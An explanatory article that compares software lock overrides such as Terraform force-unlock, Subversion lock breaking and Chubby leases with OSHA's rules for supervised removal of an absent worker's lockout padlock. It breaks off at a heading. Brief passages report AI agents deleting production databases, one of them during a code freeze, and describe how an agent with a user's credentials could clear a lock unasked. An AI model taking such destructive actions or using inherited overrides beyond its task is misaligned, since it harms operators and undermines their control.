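# Overriding software locks: force-unlock, admin bypass and break-glass compared with supervised lock removal

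## Why software locks have overrides

A software lock is a marker or rule that stops others from changing a resource while it is in use or under protection. Programs and people put locks on files, databases, code repositories and groups of servers. Most of these locks have an override, because the program or person that set a lock cannot always remove it.

The clearest example is automated deployment, in which a program installs new software on a company's servers. Before changing anything, the program sets a lock so that a second run cannot alter the same servers at the same time. If the machine running the program crashes halfway through, the lock stays in place because the only program that would have removed it has stopped. Every later deployment, including any urgent repair, then halts when it finds the lock, until someone clears it by hand.

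Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp for setting up and changing cloud infrastructure, behaves this way. It keeps a record of what it manages, called the state. According to HashiCorp's *State Locking*, it locks that record during every operation that could write to it, wherever the underlying storage supports locking, and does not continue if it fails to get the lock. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Workflow to Unlock Development Cluster Terraform State* (2026) reproduces the error message that engineers then see. The message names an automated runner as the lock's owner and dates the lock to the morning of 11 June 2026; the lock itself stands in the way of deleting a development cluster, a group of machines for trial work. The ministry's remedy is a ready-made workflow. An engineer enters the cluster's name, the environment and the lock's identifier, and the workflow removes the lock.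 The runbook gives no reason for the leftover lock and lists no step for finding out whether the runner was still working. (The file path in the message includes the words "lock-deletion-test", so the staff may well have staged the example.)

A lock's *holder* is the person or process that set it and is responsible for releasing it. A *stale lock* is one that stays in place after its holder has stopped working. In Terraform, this usually happens because a run ended abruptly before it could release the lock, according to *How to Resolve Terraform Error Acquiring the State Lock*, a guide by the vendor Spacelift. An *override* is any built-in way to lift, ignore or pass a lock without its holder releasing it. Designers include overrides on purpose, so they are not security holes. Terraform's force-unlock command lifts a lock, while its `-lock=false` option ignores the lock for one command, which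 HashiCorp advises against. On the code-hosting service GitHub, some administrators can pass a lock by merging code without the review that everyone else still needs.

### Three kinds of lock

Engineers use the word for at least three arrangements, and an override does something different in each.

*Mutual exclusion* allows only one writer at a time. The deployment lock works this way, as does the lock on a single file in Subversion, a system that stores successive versions of a team's files. The harm from a mistaken override depends on why the lock was there. In an essay on locks in distributed systems (systems whose parts run on separate machines and fail separately), Kleppmann (2016) distinguishes locks for efficiency from locks for correctness. An efficiency lock prevents duplicate work. If it fails, the company pays a few cents more for computing, or a customer gets the same email twice.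 If a correctness lock fails, two writers change the same data at once, and the results he lists range from a corrupted file to the wrong dose of a drug for a patient. The lock may look the same in both cases, so anyone about to clear one has to know what it was for.

*Protection rules* forbid a change until a condition is met, typically review by a second person. They apply even when nobody is using the resource. The holder is whoever wrote the rule, usually an administrator. The rule has no natural end, so it does not go stale when a machine crashes. People override it because they cannot meet the condition in time, for example when the site is down and the only reviewer is asleep.

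*Status flags* mark a resource as closed, often for maintenance. In Kubernetes, a system that spreads software over a pool of machines, an operator can *cordon* a machine to close it to new work and *uncordon* it later. The operator may have closed it for a disk replacement or an investigation, and a colleague can seldom tell which from the flag alone. Anyone reopening the machine uses the same command, so a release by the operator who closed it looks the same as an override by someone else.

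### Enforced locks and requests

Locks also differ in whether they stop a program that ignores them. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a service that many of Google's internal systems used to coordinate their work. Chubby's locks are *advisory*, meaning that a lock on a file conflicts only with other attempts to take the same lock. A program that never asks for the lock can still read and write the file if it has the ordinary permissions. Google rejected *mandatory* locks, which make the locked object inaccessible to everyone but the holder, for three reasons. Chubby often guarded resources that belonged to other services, and Google would have had to modify those services extensively to enforce mandatory locks. Administrators needed to reach locked files for debugging, and in a large system they could not tell users to close their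 applications or reboot, as they might on a personal computer. Burrows also saw little value in the extra protection, because a buggy or malicious process has many other ways to corrupt data.

The point about administrators amounts to making the lock possible to bypass from the start. That was a reasonable trade-off among Google's own engineers, whose programs checked for the lock by convention, but it gives much less protection against a newcomer, human or otherwise, who does not know the convention.

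A code freeze announced in a chat message is weaker still, because it is only a request to change nothing for a while, and no software blocks changes. In July 2025, for example, an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze. Force-unlocking a file takes a deliberate step that a system can log, but someone can breach a freeze just by missing or forgetting the message. Restricting who can use an override doesn't prevent this, because no override is needed.

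### Why a lock needs a way out

Kleppmann points out that a program that crashes while holding a lock could keep it forever, so he recommends that locks in distributed systems always have a time limit. Engineers call a lock with an expiry time a *lease*.

Software locks need overrides because the person who locked a file may be away when someone else needs to change it. The Subversion book, the manual for the version-control system, gives the example of Harry, who locks a file, forgets about it and goes on vacation. Sally waits to edit the file and finally has to get an administrator to release the lock. On a Subversion mailing list in 2006, a programmer described a similar problem at his workplace, which used locking for everything in another version-control system, PVCS. The developer who had locked a key file would be missing just when something critical had to happen. A group on another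 floor ran the version control, and it took "an act of god (or senior management)" to get a lock broken. He considered this a reason not to use locking at all.

A lock's holder may also be present but unable to release it. When a user locks a file, Apache Subversion stores a token, which acts as a key, in that user's working copy of the files. Subversion's design notes provide for breaking a lock when it belongs to another user or when the token is unavailable. A user whose laptop dies therefore needs an override to release their own lock.

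A lock that can't be released can cause an outage, and Burrows guarded against this in the design of Chubby. A program needs permission to write to a file before it can lock it, even in the shared mode meant for readers, so that a program with only read access can't block a writer. If a program fails while holding a lock, Chubby can keep other programs from taking the lock for a period the first program requested, which in 2006 was limited to one minute. Without that limit, a faulty program could have made a resource unavailable indefinitely.

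### Dead or slow

Every override for an absent holder is difficult because a dead holder looks the same from outside as a slow one. Neither responds, but the slow one will later resume its work.

In Kleppmann's example, a program takes a lease on a file, reads the file, prepares its changes and then freezes. It may freeze because of garbage collection, when the software running the program stops it to reclaim memory, usually for an instant but sometimes for several minutes. Meanwhile the lease expires, and a second program takes the lock and writes to the file. The first program then resumes with no sign that any time has passed and overwrites the second one's work. Checking the lease just before writing does not prevent this, because the program can freeze between the check and the write. Slow networks can have the same effect. GitHub once had data packets arrive about 90 seconds late, and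 with a delay like that, a write sent while the lease is valid can reach the storage after the lease has expired. The database HBase used to have this bug. Kleppmann concludes that a timeout is "just a guess" that something is wrong.

Etcd's developers publish two small programs that reproduce the failure in etcd, a data store that other systems use for coordination, along with a known cure called the *fencing token*. This is a number that rises each time the lock is granted, so the resource can reject late writes from a former holder. If the resource can't check these numbers, the only option is to wait before granting the lock again. Chubby waits up to a minute so that late messages from a failed holder can arrive before anyone else takes the lock, though Burrows calls this delay imperfect.

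The holder of a lock can also be in doubt. A Chubby client that has lost contact with the service for long enough cannot tell whether it still holds its locks. The client library then blocks the application's calls to Chubby and waits, by default, another 45 seconds before it treats the session as lost. A well-built holder stops when it is unsure of its lock, but many holders are not built to do this, and a person with a half-finished edit on a laptop usually does not know that the lock may be gone.

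People who clear locks by hand have to make the same guess, though usually with better evidence. Spacelift advises comparing the owner and time recorded in the lock with recent deployments, and asking the team if unsure, because removing a valid lock can corrupt the state. HashiCorp is stricter. It advises using force-unlock only on one's own lock, and only after automatic unlocking has failed, because clearing someone else's lock could allow multiple writers. US workplace rules similarly require an employer to make certain checks before removing an absent worker's padlock from a machine.

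### Agents with their operators' credentials

AI agents now encounter these locks too. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, defines an AI agent as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model, typically a large language model, only produces output. Tools turn that output into actions, such as running a command on a computer or calling a cloud service, and the loop feeds each result back to the model, which then produces its next output. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page from the US standards agency NIST, lists deploying code to production as one such action and describes agents as working with limited human supervision.

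Brooker contrasts agents with traditional scripted workflows, which get stuck at the first exception nobody planned for. A leftover lock is one such exception. A scripted deployment stops at the error message and waits for a person, while an agent can read the message, find the command that clears the lock and run it if its credentials allow.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and login sessions by which a system recognizes an account, and an agent often uses its operator's. Gyorffy explains in *Your coding agent has your keys* that on a developer's own machine, the agent's process inherits the user's identity, file permissions and environment settings, and usually network access. GitHub warns users of Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, that under automatic approval the agent has the same access to files as they do and can run any command they can. By default, the agent asks before it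 first uses a tool that could modify files. But a user who wants to remove one file and approves the deletion command for the whole session has also approved every other deletion the command can perform.

Cloud accounts extend a coding agent's reach further. Imperva's *Using Bedrock with Claude Code?*, a security vendor's article, describes a developer who wants to give an agent access to one Amazon service but, to save time, pastes in the keys they use for everyday work. The agent can then access everything the developer can, including production databases and the system that assigns permissions.

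In these cases, the agent gets the operator's override without anyone deciding to grant it, because the agent acts as the operator and the system checks permissions by account. The Subversion book (2010) explains that anyone may release a lock under the default configuration, so an agent with any user's login could presumably clear every lock in the repository.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for agent authorization, favours deliberately letting an employee's assistant inherit the employee's rights to documents, so that the organization does not have to write its access policy twice. In Brooker's simplest case, an agent also works for a human user but inherits only a subset of the user's authorizations, and it can override a lock only if that subset includes the override. The subset can be small. GitHub, for example, limits its cloud-based Copilot agent to simple pushes, holds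 it to the repository's protection rules and does not let it approve or merge a change. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys other designs, in which an intermediary keeps the credentials and the agent never has them.

When an agent inherits a user's access, it also becomes harder to tell from the record which of them acted. When Copilot CLI proposes a change to a repository, GitHub marks the user as the author. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) criticizes agents that impersonate users in ways that outside services cannot detect, and recommends access tokens that name both the user who delegated the task and the agent that carried it out. Without such tokens or a similar measure, the log entry for a cleared lock shows the user's name even if the agent cleared it.

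### What to ask of an override

Overrides differ most in who may use them, what that person must check first, who is told, and what happens when the holder returns. By default, Subversion lets anyone override a lock, while overrides at the PVCS workplace had to involve a department on another floor and sometimes its superiors. The Ministry of Justice's workflow requires the lock's identifier, which helps prevent clearing the wrong lock but doesn't show that the holder has stopped.

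People who override a lock can easily neglect to tell its holder. In TortoiseSVN, a Windows program for working with Subversion, users find out that somebody has broken or stolen their lock only if they ask the program to check. According to the manual, taking a lock without telling its holder can lead to lost work. The original holder may also overwrite the work of the person who took the lock. If a colleague takes over the lock on a file that Subversion cannot merge, such as an image, edits the file and releases the lock, the original holder can return from holiday and check in their old edits on top. Subversion keeps both versions, but somebody has to notice that the colleague's edits are missing from the current one.

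## Lockout-tagout: removing an absent worker's lock

Lockout-tagout is the industrial practice of locking or tagging a machine's energy source off while someone works on the machine. A mechanic who has to reach into a conveyor first switches off its power, then padlocks the switch so that nobody can turn it back on, and keeps the key. If the mechanic goes home and leaves the padlock on, the conveyor cannot run. The factory then has much the same problem as a software team with a stale lock, except that wrongly assuming the lock's holder has finished working can kill someone.

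In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates lockout-tagout under 29 CFR 1910.147. The rule applies to servicing and maintenance in general industry, and excludes construction, agriculture and several other sectors. Paragraph (e) covers releasing a machine from lockout, and an exception there allows someone else to remove an absent worker's lock under the employer's direction.

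### Why each worker has a lock

The padlock goes on an *energy isolating device*, a part that physically blocks the energy, such as a circuit breaker, disconnect switch or valve. A push button does not qualify because it only acts on the machine's control circuit. After locking the device in the off position, the worker releases or restrains any stored energy, for example in a spring or a raised part, and then verifies that the machine is de-energized, often by trying to start it. If the device cannot take a lock, the worker attaches a tag, which warns people but does not physically hold the device in the off position.

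Under the rule, an *authorized employee* is a person who locks or tags out a machine to service it. Only the authorized employees doing the work may apply the locks. Each lock must show who applied it, serve no other purpose, and be strong enough that forcing it off requires bolt cutters or a similar tool.

A worker who switches off the power without locking it depends on everyone else knowing that it is off. OSHA's *The Control of Hazardous Energy* (2008), a directive for the agency's inspectors, describes an accident at a concrete-pipe plant in Tennessee. Nobody saw the accident, but investigators concluded that the operator of a concrete mixer had switched it off at the breaker, without a lock, and gone to make a phone call. A 25-year-old laborer then came to clean the mixer. He flipped the same breaker, thinking he was turning the power off, and climbed in. When the operator returned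 and pressed the mixer's own switch to check that the power was off, the mixer started, and the laborer died of his injuries. A padlock on the breaker would have stopped the laborer from moving it, and the name on the padlock would have shown him whom to ask.

OSHA explained why the lock has to be personal in the notice that accompanied the rule, OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989). Workers rely on having put the lock on themselves and on its staying there while they are in danger, so the whole system depends on people respecting each other's locks. OSHA therefore assumes that anyone whose lock is on a machine is working on that machine. (An expired software lease carries the opposite presumption.)

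OSHA's 1988 proposal would have relaxed this for crews by letting a group work under a single lock belonging to one employee, who would answer for everybody's safety. After comments and public hearings, OSHA decided that each crew member must also attach a personal lock. In a common arrangement, the keys to the locks on the machine go into a lockbox, and every worker puts a padlock on the box, so nobody can reach the keys until all the workers have removed their padlocks. This matters most on big jobs. Chemical manufacturers told the agency that some overhauls involve a hundred or more isolation points and at least 25 workers, far too many for one person to track from memory.

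OSHA gave several reasons for the change. With a personal lock, workers have some control over their own protection and can check for themselves that the power is off before they lock on. Their colleagues can see that they are still at work, and the person in charge can see from the remaining padlocks that the job is unfinished and restoring power is not yet safe.

### Putting a machine back into service

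Paragraph (e) requires the authorized employees to inspect the work area before anyone restores power. They must clear away whatever does not belong there and make sure that the machine's components are intact, which includes putting back any guards they took off. During the rulemaking, one commenter wanted to limit the clearing to objects that could cause injury or damage. OSHA refused because almost any stray object could hurt someone when the machine restarts, and it did not want workers to judge each item.

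The workers must also check that everyone is in a safe position or out of the area. A look around is usually enough on a small machine, but a large installation may need horns or bells. OSHA describes a simple method in which the foreman asks the workers whether they have finished and then makes a spot check.

After the locks come off, and before anyone starts the machine, the employer or an authorized employee must notify the *affected employees*, meaning the people who operate the machine or work around it. A nonbinding sample procedure in the rule's appendix adds a check that the controls are in neutral before the locks come off. Otherwise, a machine left switched on might start as soon as the power returned.

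Finally, the employee who applied each lock must be the one to remove it. A foreman inspecting the area may overlook someone lying behind a machine, but the machine can't be started until that person comes out and removes their padlock.

### The exception for an absent worker

OSHA's 1988 proposal contained two exceptions to the rule that a lock must be removed by its owner. One was for a worker who was unavailable, for instance because of sudden illness, injury or a lost key. The other was for complex systems in which removal by the owner was not feasible, such as a power network where a central operator directs field workers at remote sites. Of the nine commenters who discussed the proposal, two thought the exceptions so broad that they would nullify the rule, three considered any exception unsafe, and four wanted more leeway for employers. OSHA kept only the exception for an unavailable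 worker and attached conditions to it.

Under the final text in the eCFR, when the authorized employee who applied a lock is not available to remove it, someone else may do so under the employer's direction. The employer must already have developed and documented a specific procedure for such removals, trained people in it, and made it part of the company's energy control program. The employer must also demonstrate that the procedure is as safe as removal by the owner. At a minimum, the procedure has to include the following:

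- The employer verifies that the worker who applied the lock is not at the facility.
- The employer makes all reasonable efforts to contact the worker to tell them that their lock has been removed.
- The employer ensures that the worker knows this before resuming work at the facility.

The whole arrangement, which can be called *supervised removal*, replaces only the requirement that the owner take off the lock. The inspection, the check for people and the notice before starting still apply.

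It is less clear whether an employer may use the exception only in an emergency. In its 1989 notice, OSHA reserved it for "a true emergency, and not merely because the employee is not available". The rule itself has no emergency condition and requires only that the worker be unavailable. A mechanic who has gone home for the night is unavailable, even if waiting until morning would only leave a production line idle. OSHA's later guidance follows the rule. *Release from Lockout/Tagout*, a tutorial for employers, gives unavailability as the circumstance in which someone else may remove the lock. In its 2008 directive, OSHA still calls the situation rare and forbids removal for mere convenience, but the passage on removal does not require an emergency. An employer who carries out every check can therefore probably use the exception to remove a forgotten padlock from a machine that the next shift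 needs.

Each condition guards against a particular mistake. Requiring the employer's direction keeps the decision away from whoever is waiting for the machine, since an operator with a production target has a strong incentive to assume, without checking, that a padlock was left on by mistake. The rule does not specify how senior the person who decides must be, and a manager need not cut the lock personally, but the employer is responsible for the result.

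The procedure has to exist beforehand because a supervisor who invents the checks while a production line stands idle is likely to leave some out. OSHA's directive lists the steps for removal by another person among the topics a company's general lockout policy may need to cover. An employer without such a procedure cannot use the exception, even if the lock was left behind by mistake.

The employer must show that its procedure is as safe as having workers remove their own locks, so the three listed steps may not be enough everywhere. When workers remove their own locks, everyone knows where they are. At a site where nobody records who comes and goes, the employer would need another way to be nearly as certain of where the absent worker is.

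Verifying the worker's absence prevents the most direct accident, in which someone restores power while the worker is inside the machine. The check covers the whole facility because a mechanic who is not at the machine may have gone to fetch a part and may soon return. The rule does not specify how to check, but an unanswered phone call would be poor evidence, since a person inside a tank may not hear the phone.

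The employer must try to notify the worker but does not need the worker's consent. Read literally, the rule would even allow the employer to call after removing the lock, because the required message is that the lock has already been removed. Calling beforehand is more useful, since the worker may know that the repair is only half done. If the worker does not answer, the employer may still remove the lock after making all reasonable efforts to reach them.

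The last condition has no such allowance. Even if every call has failed, the employer must ensure that the worker learns of the removal before he or she resumes work. Otherwise, a mechanic who left a machine locked could return believing that it still is, much as a paused program can resume and act as though its expired lease were still valid. OSHA wrote that the steps protect the lock's owner from the machine's energy during and after the removal.

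Employers can face penalties under this paragraph. *Secretary of Labor v. U.S. Postal Service*, a case before OSHRC, the federal commission that hears challenges to OSHA citations, concerns a mail-processing center in Portland, Oregon. In June 2022, OSHA alleged a serious violation of (e)(3) there, along with repeat violations of the rules on lockout training and machine guarding, and proposed penalties totaling $148,137. The Postal Service contested the citation, leading to a three-day hearing in March 2023. An allegation under (e)(3) does not by itself mean that someone cut off a colleague's lock, because the paragraph contains both the general rule and the exception.

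OSHA's injury estimates also don't show how well supervised removal works. In 1989, OSHA expected the new rule to prevent about 122 deaths a year, but that figure covers every kind of failure to control a machine's energy, including cases where nobody locked the machine.

### When a handover fails

An ordinary shift change should not require the exception. The rule has a separate provision for passing protection from one shift to the next, and OSHA accepts several ways of doing it. Where shifts overlap, the incoming worker can put on a padlock before the outgoing worker takes theirs off. Where they do not, the outgoing worker can leave an interim lock or tag that marks the machine as still out of service, and the incoming worker removes it after attaching a personal lock. Many plants use a *job lock*, which goes on first and comes off last, and whose key passes from one shift's responsible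 employee to the next. The incoming workers must also verify for themselves that the power is off, since they may not rely on the word of someone who has left for the day. (OSHA allows an alternative for complex jobs with many workers and isolation points.)

Supervised removal is for cases where this handover did not happen. Suppose a mechanic on the day shift locks out a packing conveyor at two o'clock to replace a bearing. She finishes the job, forgets her padlock and leaves at four. The evening shift needs the conveyor at six. An operator finds the padlock, reads her name on it and calls the evening supervisor, who is trained in the plant's removal procedure.

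The supervisor checks the gate records, which show that the mechanic left at four and has not come back. He also reaches the day supervisor, who saw her drive away. He calls the mechanic twice, gets no answer and leaves a message saying he is about to remove her lock. He then walks the length of the conveyor to check that the guards are in place, no tools are lying around and nobody is near the moving parts. He has a maintenance worker cut the padlock, then tells the operators that the lock is off before they start the conveyor.

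The rule still requires the plant to make sure the mechanic knows her padlock is gone, but it doesn't prescribe a method. Here, the supervisor blocks her entry badge so that in the morning she has to report to the shift office, where her own supervisor tells her about the padlock before she goes to the floor. If nobody told her, she might go straight to the conveyor to tighten one more bolt and reach in, trusting a padlock that is no longer there. The rule also requires workers to verify that the power is off before they start work on a locked-out machine, but she did that the day before and might not think to do it again.

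If the mechanic had stayed for overtime in another building on the site, the gate records would show her as present, and the supervisor would have to find her and ask her to remove the padlock. If the bearing cover were still off, the conveyor could not go back into service that evening. To finish the repair, a second mechanic would put his own padlock on the switch before the supervisor had hers cut off, so that the switch was never without a lock.

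### Bolt cutters or a master key

The maintenance worker in the example used bolt cutters. For several years, OSHA required employers to destroy an absent worker's padlock to remove it. The manufacturer Honeywell had asked whether it could use a master key to open the individually keyed padlocks it gave its workers. In July 1995, OSHA (1995) replied that employers could not use a master or duplicate key, whether the worker was away or merely did not have the key. The employer had to follow the procedure in (e)(3) and then destroy the lock with bolt cutters or by equivalent means.

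OSHA was concerned about spare keys in general and wanted each padlock and its key to stay under the exclusive control of the worker the lock protected. If a worker found that the key to a machine's padlock was missing, work on that machine had to stop until another padlock was in place, because whoever had the missing key could open the lock. A master key creates the same risk for every padlock it fits, even when nobody is absent.

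Another advantage of destroying the lock, which OSHA did not mention in the letter, is that its owner will probably notice, because nobody can put a cut padlock back on the switch. A person with a master key can open a padlock, run the machine and close the padlock again without leaving a trace.

In July 1999, Gretchen Busch, a project manager at an Ohio firm whose customer had asked for a written lockout program, questioned this policy. She correctly noted that (e)(3) neither prohibits a master key nor calls for bolt cutters. The rule mentions bolt cutters elsewhere, but only to describe how hard a lock should be to remove.

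OSHA (2000) agreed with her in a letter dated 28 February 2000 and rescinded the Honeywell letter. An employer may use a master key if the removal takes place under the employer's direction and meets all the requirements of the exception. The employer also needs a reliable way to restrict access to the key to people who are both authorized and trained. OSHA still preferred "one person, one lock, one key", but no longer regarded it as the only compliant practice.

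OSHA's main argument was that safe removal depends on effective procedures, careful training and accountability, not on the tool. This is persuasive about the moment of removal, since a supervisor who cuts a padlock without locating its owner endangers that person as much as one who opens it with a key. The Honeywell letter had required the same checks, so the dispute was only over whether destroying the lock added something essential.

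Using a master key is quick and quiet, like using an override permission on a software account, whereas cutting a padlock takes effort and is easy to notice. Restricting access to the master key has to make up for that difference. OSHA did not explain in the letter how to restrict access, though a locked cabinet and a register of every use would be obvious choices. If a plant instead left its master key on a hook in the supervisors' office, its workers would have less protection than under the old policy.

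OSHA kept the destruction requirement for tags. In a footnote to the 2000 letter, it pointed out that the rule itself requires this, because a tag's fastening must be impossible to release or reuse. The fastening must be about as good as a one-piece nylon cable tie, with an unlocking strength of at least 50 pounds. A tag cannot physically hold a switch in place, but this kind of fastening at least stops people from slipping the tag off and putting it back.

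OSHA's 2000 policy still appears to be in effect. OSHA has archived the Honeywell letter with a notice that it may no longer represent the agency's policy, and OSHA's *Letters of Interpretation*, an index of current guidance on the rule, still includes the letter that replaced it.

### When the worker is still on site

A master key makes it tempting to remove a lock without finding its owner. OSHA addressed this in July 2006, in reply to a question about a power station. The station's staff kept the keys to its equipment locks in a group lockbox, which the shift supervisor secured with a gold lock and each worker secured with a personal one. Sometimes the staff had to remove one of the equipment locks briefly to test the equipment. The question was whether the supervisor could then remove that one lock with bolt cutters or a master device, without opening the box.

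OSHA (2006) answered that a supervisor may not remove the equipment lock without the key from the lockbox. The supervisor can get that key only after every worker takes their personal lock off the box, which gives each worker control over the power. Removing the equipment lock any other way bypasses that control. The agency added that convenience does not justify removing a lock, so it is not enough that a worker is away from the lock but still in the facility.

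The letter interprets 1910.269, a separate standard for electric power generation, and OSHA limited the letter to the situation in the question. But in its 2008 directive, OSHA applied the same restriction to 1910.147. Under either standard, an employer who knows that the lock's owner is on the premises has to find them.

OSHA also suggested that the power station could avoid the problem by requiring workers to remove their personal locks from the box whenever they finish their work or leave the facility. The supervisor's gold lock would stay on the box to keep the equipment out of service between shifts, and the supervisor would seldom find a lock left by a worker who had gone home.

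## Terraform: force-unlocking a state file

Terraform creates and changes servers, databases, networks and other cloud resources. Engineers list the resources they want in configuration files. Terraform compares the list with what already exists, shows the difference as a *plan*, and makes the changes in a step called *apply*. It tracks what exists in the state file, which Mintlify's documentation of Terraform's code describes as a JSON file that maps the configuration to real resources.

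Errors in the file lead to errors in the cloud. If the configuration lists a database and the state file does not, Terraform tries to create the database, even if one is already running. If the state file lists a database that is no longer in the configuration, Terraform plans to delete it. A resource missing from both can go on running and costing money until a person notices it. (Confusion over a state file also contributed to the case in which an AI agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online community for data engineers.)

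Two simultaneous runs can damage the state file even if neither fails. Each run reads the whole file, changes its own copy and writes the whole copy back, so the run that saves last erases what the other recorded. Kleppmann calls this a lost update. The runs can also conflict over the cloud resources themselves, for example if one is resizing a server while the other deletes it.

### Taking and releasing the lock

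Teams usually keep the state file in shared storage, which Terraform calls a *backend*. A common choice is S3, Amazon's file-storage service. According to HashiCorp's page on the S3 backend, locking is off by default, and teams must enable it with the `use_lockfile` setting. Older setups keep their locks in DynamoDB, an Amazon database, but HashiCorp has deprecated that method and plans to remove it.

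With the setting on, a run begins by creating a small `.tflock` file next to the state file. The write to S3 succeeds only if no file of that name exists, so two runs that start together cannot both get the lock. A run that fails to get the lock reads the existing lock file and prints its contents in an error message. A run can also keep trying until a time limit passes, pausing for one second after the first attempt and doubling the pause up to 16 seconds.

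HashiCorp's source code gives the lock record seven fields:

- a random ID
- the operation in progress
- any extra information that the program supplies
- the user and machine, in the form user@hostname
- the version of Terraform
- the time at which the run took the lock
- the path to the state file

An engineer can learn from the lock record whom to ask and how old the lock is. But the record has no expiry time and no field that the holder updates as it works, so a lock from a run that died an hour ago looks the same as one from a run still in progress. If the holder was an automated runner, the recorded user and machine may be a generic account on a temporary server, leaving nobody to ask.

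When a run finishes normally, Terraform reads the lock file, checks that the ID matches the one it received when it took the lock, and deletes the file.

### What force-unlock does

An operator clears a lock by hand by running `terraform force-unlock` with the lock's ID. Terraform warns that the state may still be in use and proceeds only if the operator types "yes". It then calls the same function that a run uses to release its own lock. HashiCorp's *terraform force-unlock command* lists a `-force` option that skips the confirmation, so a script can clear a lock with no person present.

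The lock ID keeps an operator from removing a different lock from the one they intended. Suppose an operator copies the ID from an error message at 10:10, the original run finishes at 10:11, and another run takes the lock at 10:12. Force-unlock then fails because the new lock has a different ID. But Terraform prints the ID for anyone the lock blocks, so knowing it doesn't show that the run holding the lock has stopped or that the operator has any right to clear the lock.

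The check also has a small gap because Terraform reads the ID and then deletes the record in a separate step, so it could delete a lock that another process acquired in between. HashiCorp's programmers list combining the two steps as work still to do in a comment on the DynamoDB version.

The `-lock=false` option requires even less of the operator than force-unlock, with no lock ID or confirmation needed. It leaves the existing lock in place, and on S3 the command can still write to the state. A force-unlock at least removes the lock record, but colleagues who check the lock after a `-lock=false` run find it intact and have little reason to suspect a second writer.

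HashiCorp has softened its advice on when to use force-unlock. Its older page, *Recovering from State Disasters*, told users not to run the command until they were "completely certain" what had happened to the process that left the lock. The newer *Recover state from backup overview* advises against unlocking until the user has determined what caused the lock to get stuck. OpenTofu, an independent fork of Terraform, keeps the stricter wording in its own manual's *Recovering from State Disasters*.

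The stricter wording is safer because a process may still be running even when an operator knows why its lock is stuck. For example, a broken network connection would explain why a run has not released its lock, but the remote machine may still be carrying out the apply.

### A late write, minute by minute

Terraform gives each saved state a *serial*, a number that rises as the state changes. Suppose S3 holds state 41, which lists only a network. Run A is going to add a database, and run B, which uses a colleague's separate copy of the configuration, is going to add three web servers. For simplicity, each run saves the state only once, at the end.

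| Time | Event | State file in S3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Run A takes the lock and reads the state. | 41: network |
| 10:03 | Run A creates the database. Its virtual machine freezes before the run can save. | 41: network |
| 10:40 | An operator with an urgent change finds the lock, assumes that run A has crashed and uses force-unlock. | 41: network |
| 10:42 | Run B takes a new lock and reads the state. | 41: network |
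| 10:47 | Run B has created the web servers. It saves the state and releases its lock. | 42: network, web servers |
| 10:50 | Run A's machine resumes, and the run saves its own copy of the state. | 42: network, database |

The web servers are still running, but the state file no longer lists them. Run B reported success, so the operator has no reason to check. When somebody merges the two configurations and runs Terraform again, Terraform will plan to create three servers that already exist. The team will end up with six servers, or with errors about duplicate names.

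The order of the saves determines which resources disappear from the file. If run A had resumed at 10:45 and saved before run B did, run B's save would have erased the entry for the database.

Run A gets an error only at its last step, when it tries to release its lock and finds no lock file. By then it has already overwritten the state. Comments in HashiCorp's code provide for an error if another user has "stolen" the lock through an administrative override. Under the US lockout rule, by contrast, the employer must make sure, before a worker resumes work, that the worker knows the padlock was removed.

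#### Which checks would catch it

On S3, none of Terraform's checks would stop run A's save. HashiCorp's code for this backend (version 1.12.2) uploads the state without rechecking the lock or making S3 compare the new file with the old one. The save would fail if the upload had a condition, like the one on the lock file, that made S3 accept it only when the state had not changed since run A read it.

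Terraform does compare serials in two other situations. When somebody uploads a state file by hand with `terraform state push`, Terraform rejects the file if the state at the destination has a higher serial or a different *lineage*, a unique ID that a state keeps from its creation, according to HashiCorp's *State Storage and Locking*. When somebody applies a saved plan, Terraform rejects it if the serial has changed since someone made the plan, as a contributor to HashiCorp's forum explains in *Terraform state schema*. But this check comes before the changes begin, and run A was past that point when it froze. In the example, both saves have the serial 42, so a later reader could not tell from the number alone that one had replaced the other.

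In setups with DynamoDB, Terraform also stores a checksum of the state, a short code calculated from its contents, after each save. The next run compares the checksum with the file and, if they differ, keeps trying for ten seconds before it gives up. This catches an outdated copy of the file, but it would not catch run A, because run A replaces the checksum along with the state.

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, would reject the write. In HashiCorp's code for Terraform 1.2.3, an older version, the lock is a lease on the state file itself that never expires, and Terraform sends the lease's ID with every write. The force-unlock at 10:40 ends run A's lease, so the ID that run A sends at 10:50 is no longer valid.

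Azure's check also stops a command with `-lock=false` from writing while another run holds the lock, because the command has no lease ID to send. A user's post titled *Blob LeaseIdMissing when trying to update remote state in Azure Blob Storage* shows an error from December 2024 in which Azure refused a Terraform write because it had no lease ID. In the example, the check would keep the web servers in the state, and run A would end with an error that somebody could investigate, but the new database would still be missing from the state.

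Recovery on S3 depends on versioning, which keeps old copies of a file and which HashiCorp highly recommends turning on. With it on, run B's state survives as an earlier copy, and an engineer can use that copy to restore the missing entries. But versioning doesn't alert anyone, so the engineer first has to notice that entries are missing.

### Proving that a process has stopped

The lockout rule requires an employer to verify that the absent worker is not at the facility. This works because equipment at the facility can't injure someone who is elsewhere. A Terraform run isn't tied to one location in this way, since it can change the state from any computer with a network connection and valid credentials. A computer that its operators can't reach may still be able to reach S3.

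The mechanic also has to come back through a gate, where a supervisor can stop her and tell her that her padlock was removed. A computer that freezes during a Terraform run resumes where it stopped, without any such check, and its next instruction may save the state.

The best evidence that a run has ended comes from whoever controls the machine. HashiCorp describes a run that ends without releasing its lock because its virtual machine has been destroyed. If the cloud provider's records confirm this, the run can't resume. A deployment service's record that the job was cancelled is weaker evidence, since the service may have recorded the cancellation without being able to reach the machine. The lock's age is weaker still, because some changes take a long time. The operator in the example knew only that the lock was 40 minutes old. An AI agent that runs into the lock sees the same record, including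 the ID to copy. One benchmark for agents includes a task built around a stale lock.

After confirming that run A has stopped, the operator may still not know which cloud resources exist. If run A stops just after requesting a database from Amazon, Amazon will still finish creating it. Before starting run B, the operator therefore needs to find out whether run A is still running and what it had already requested.

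### Leases and fencing tokens

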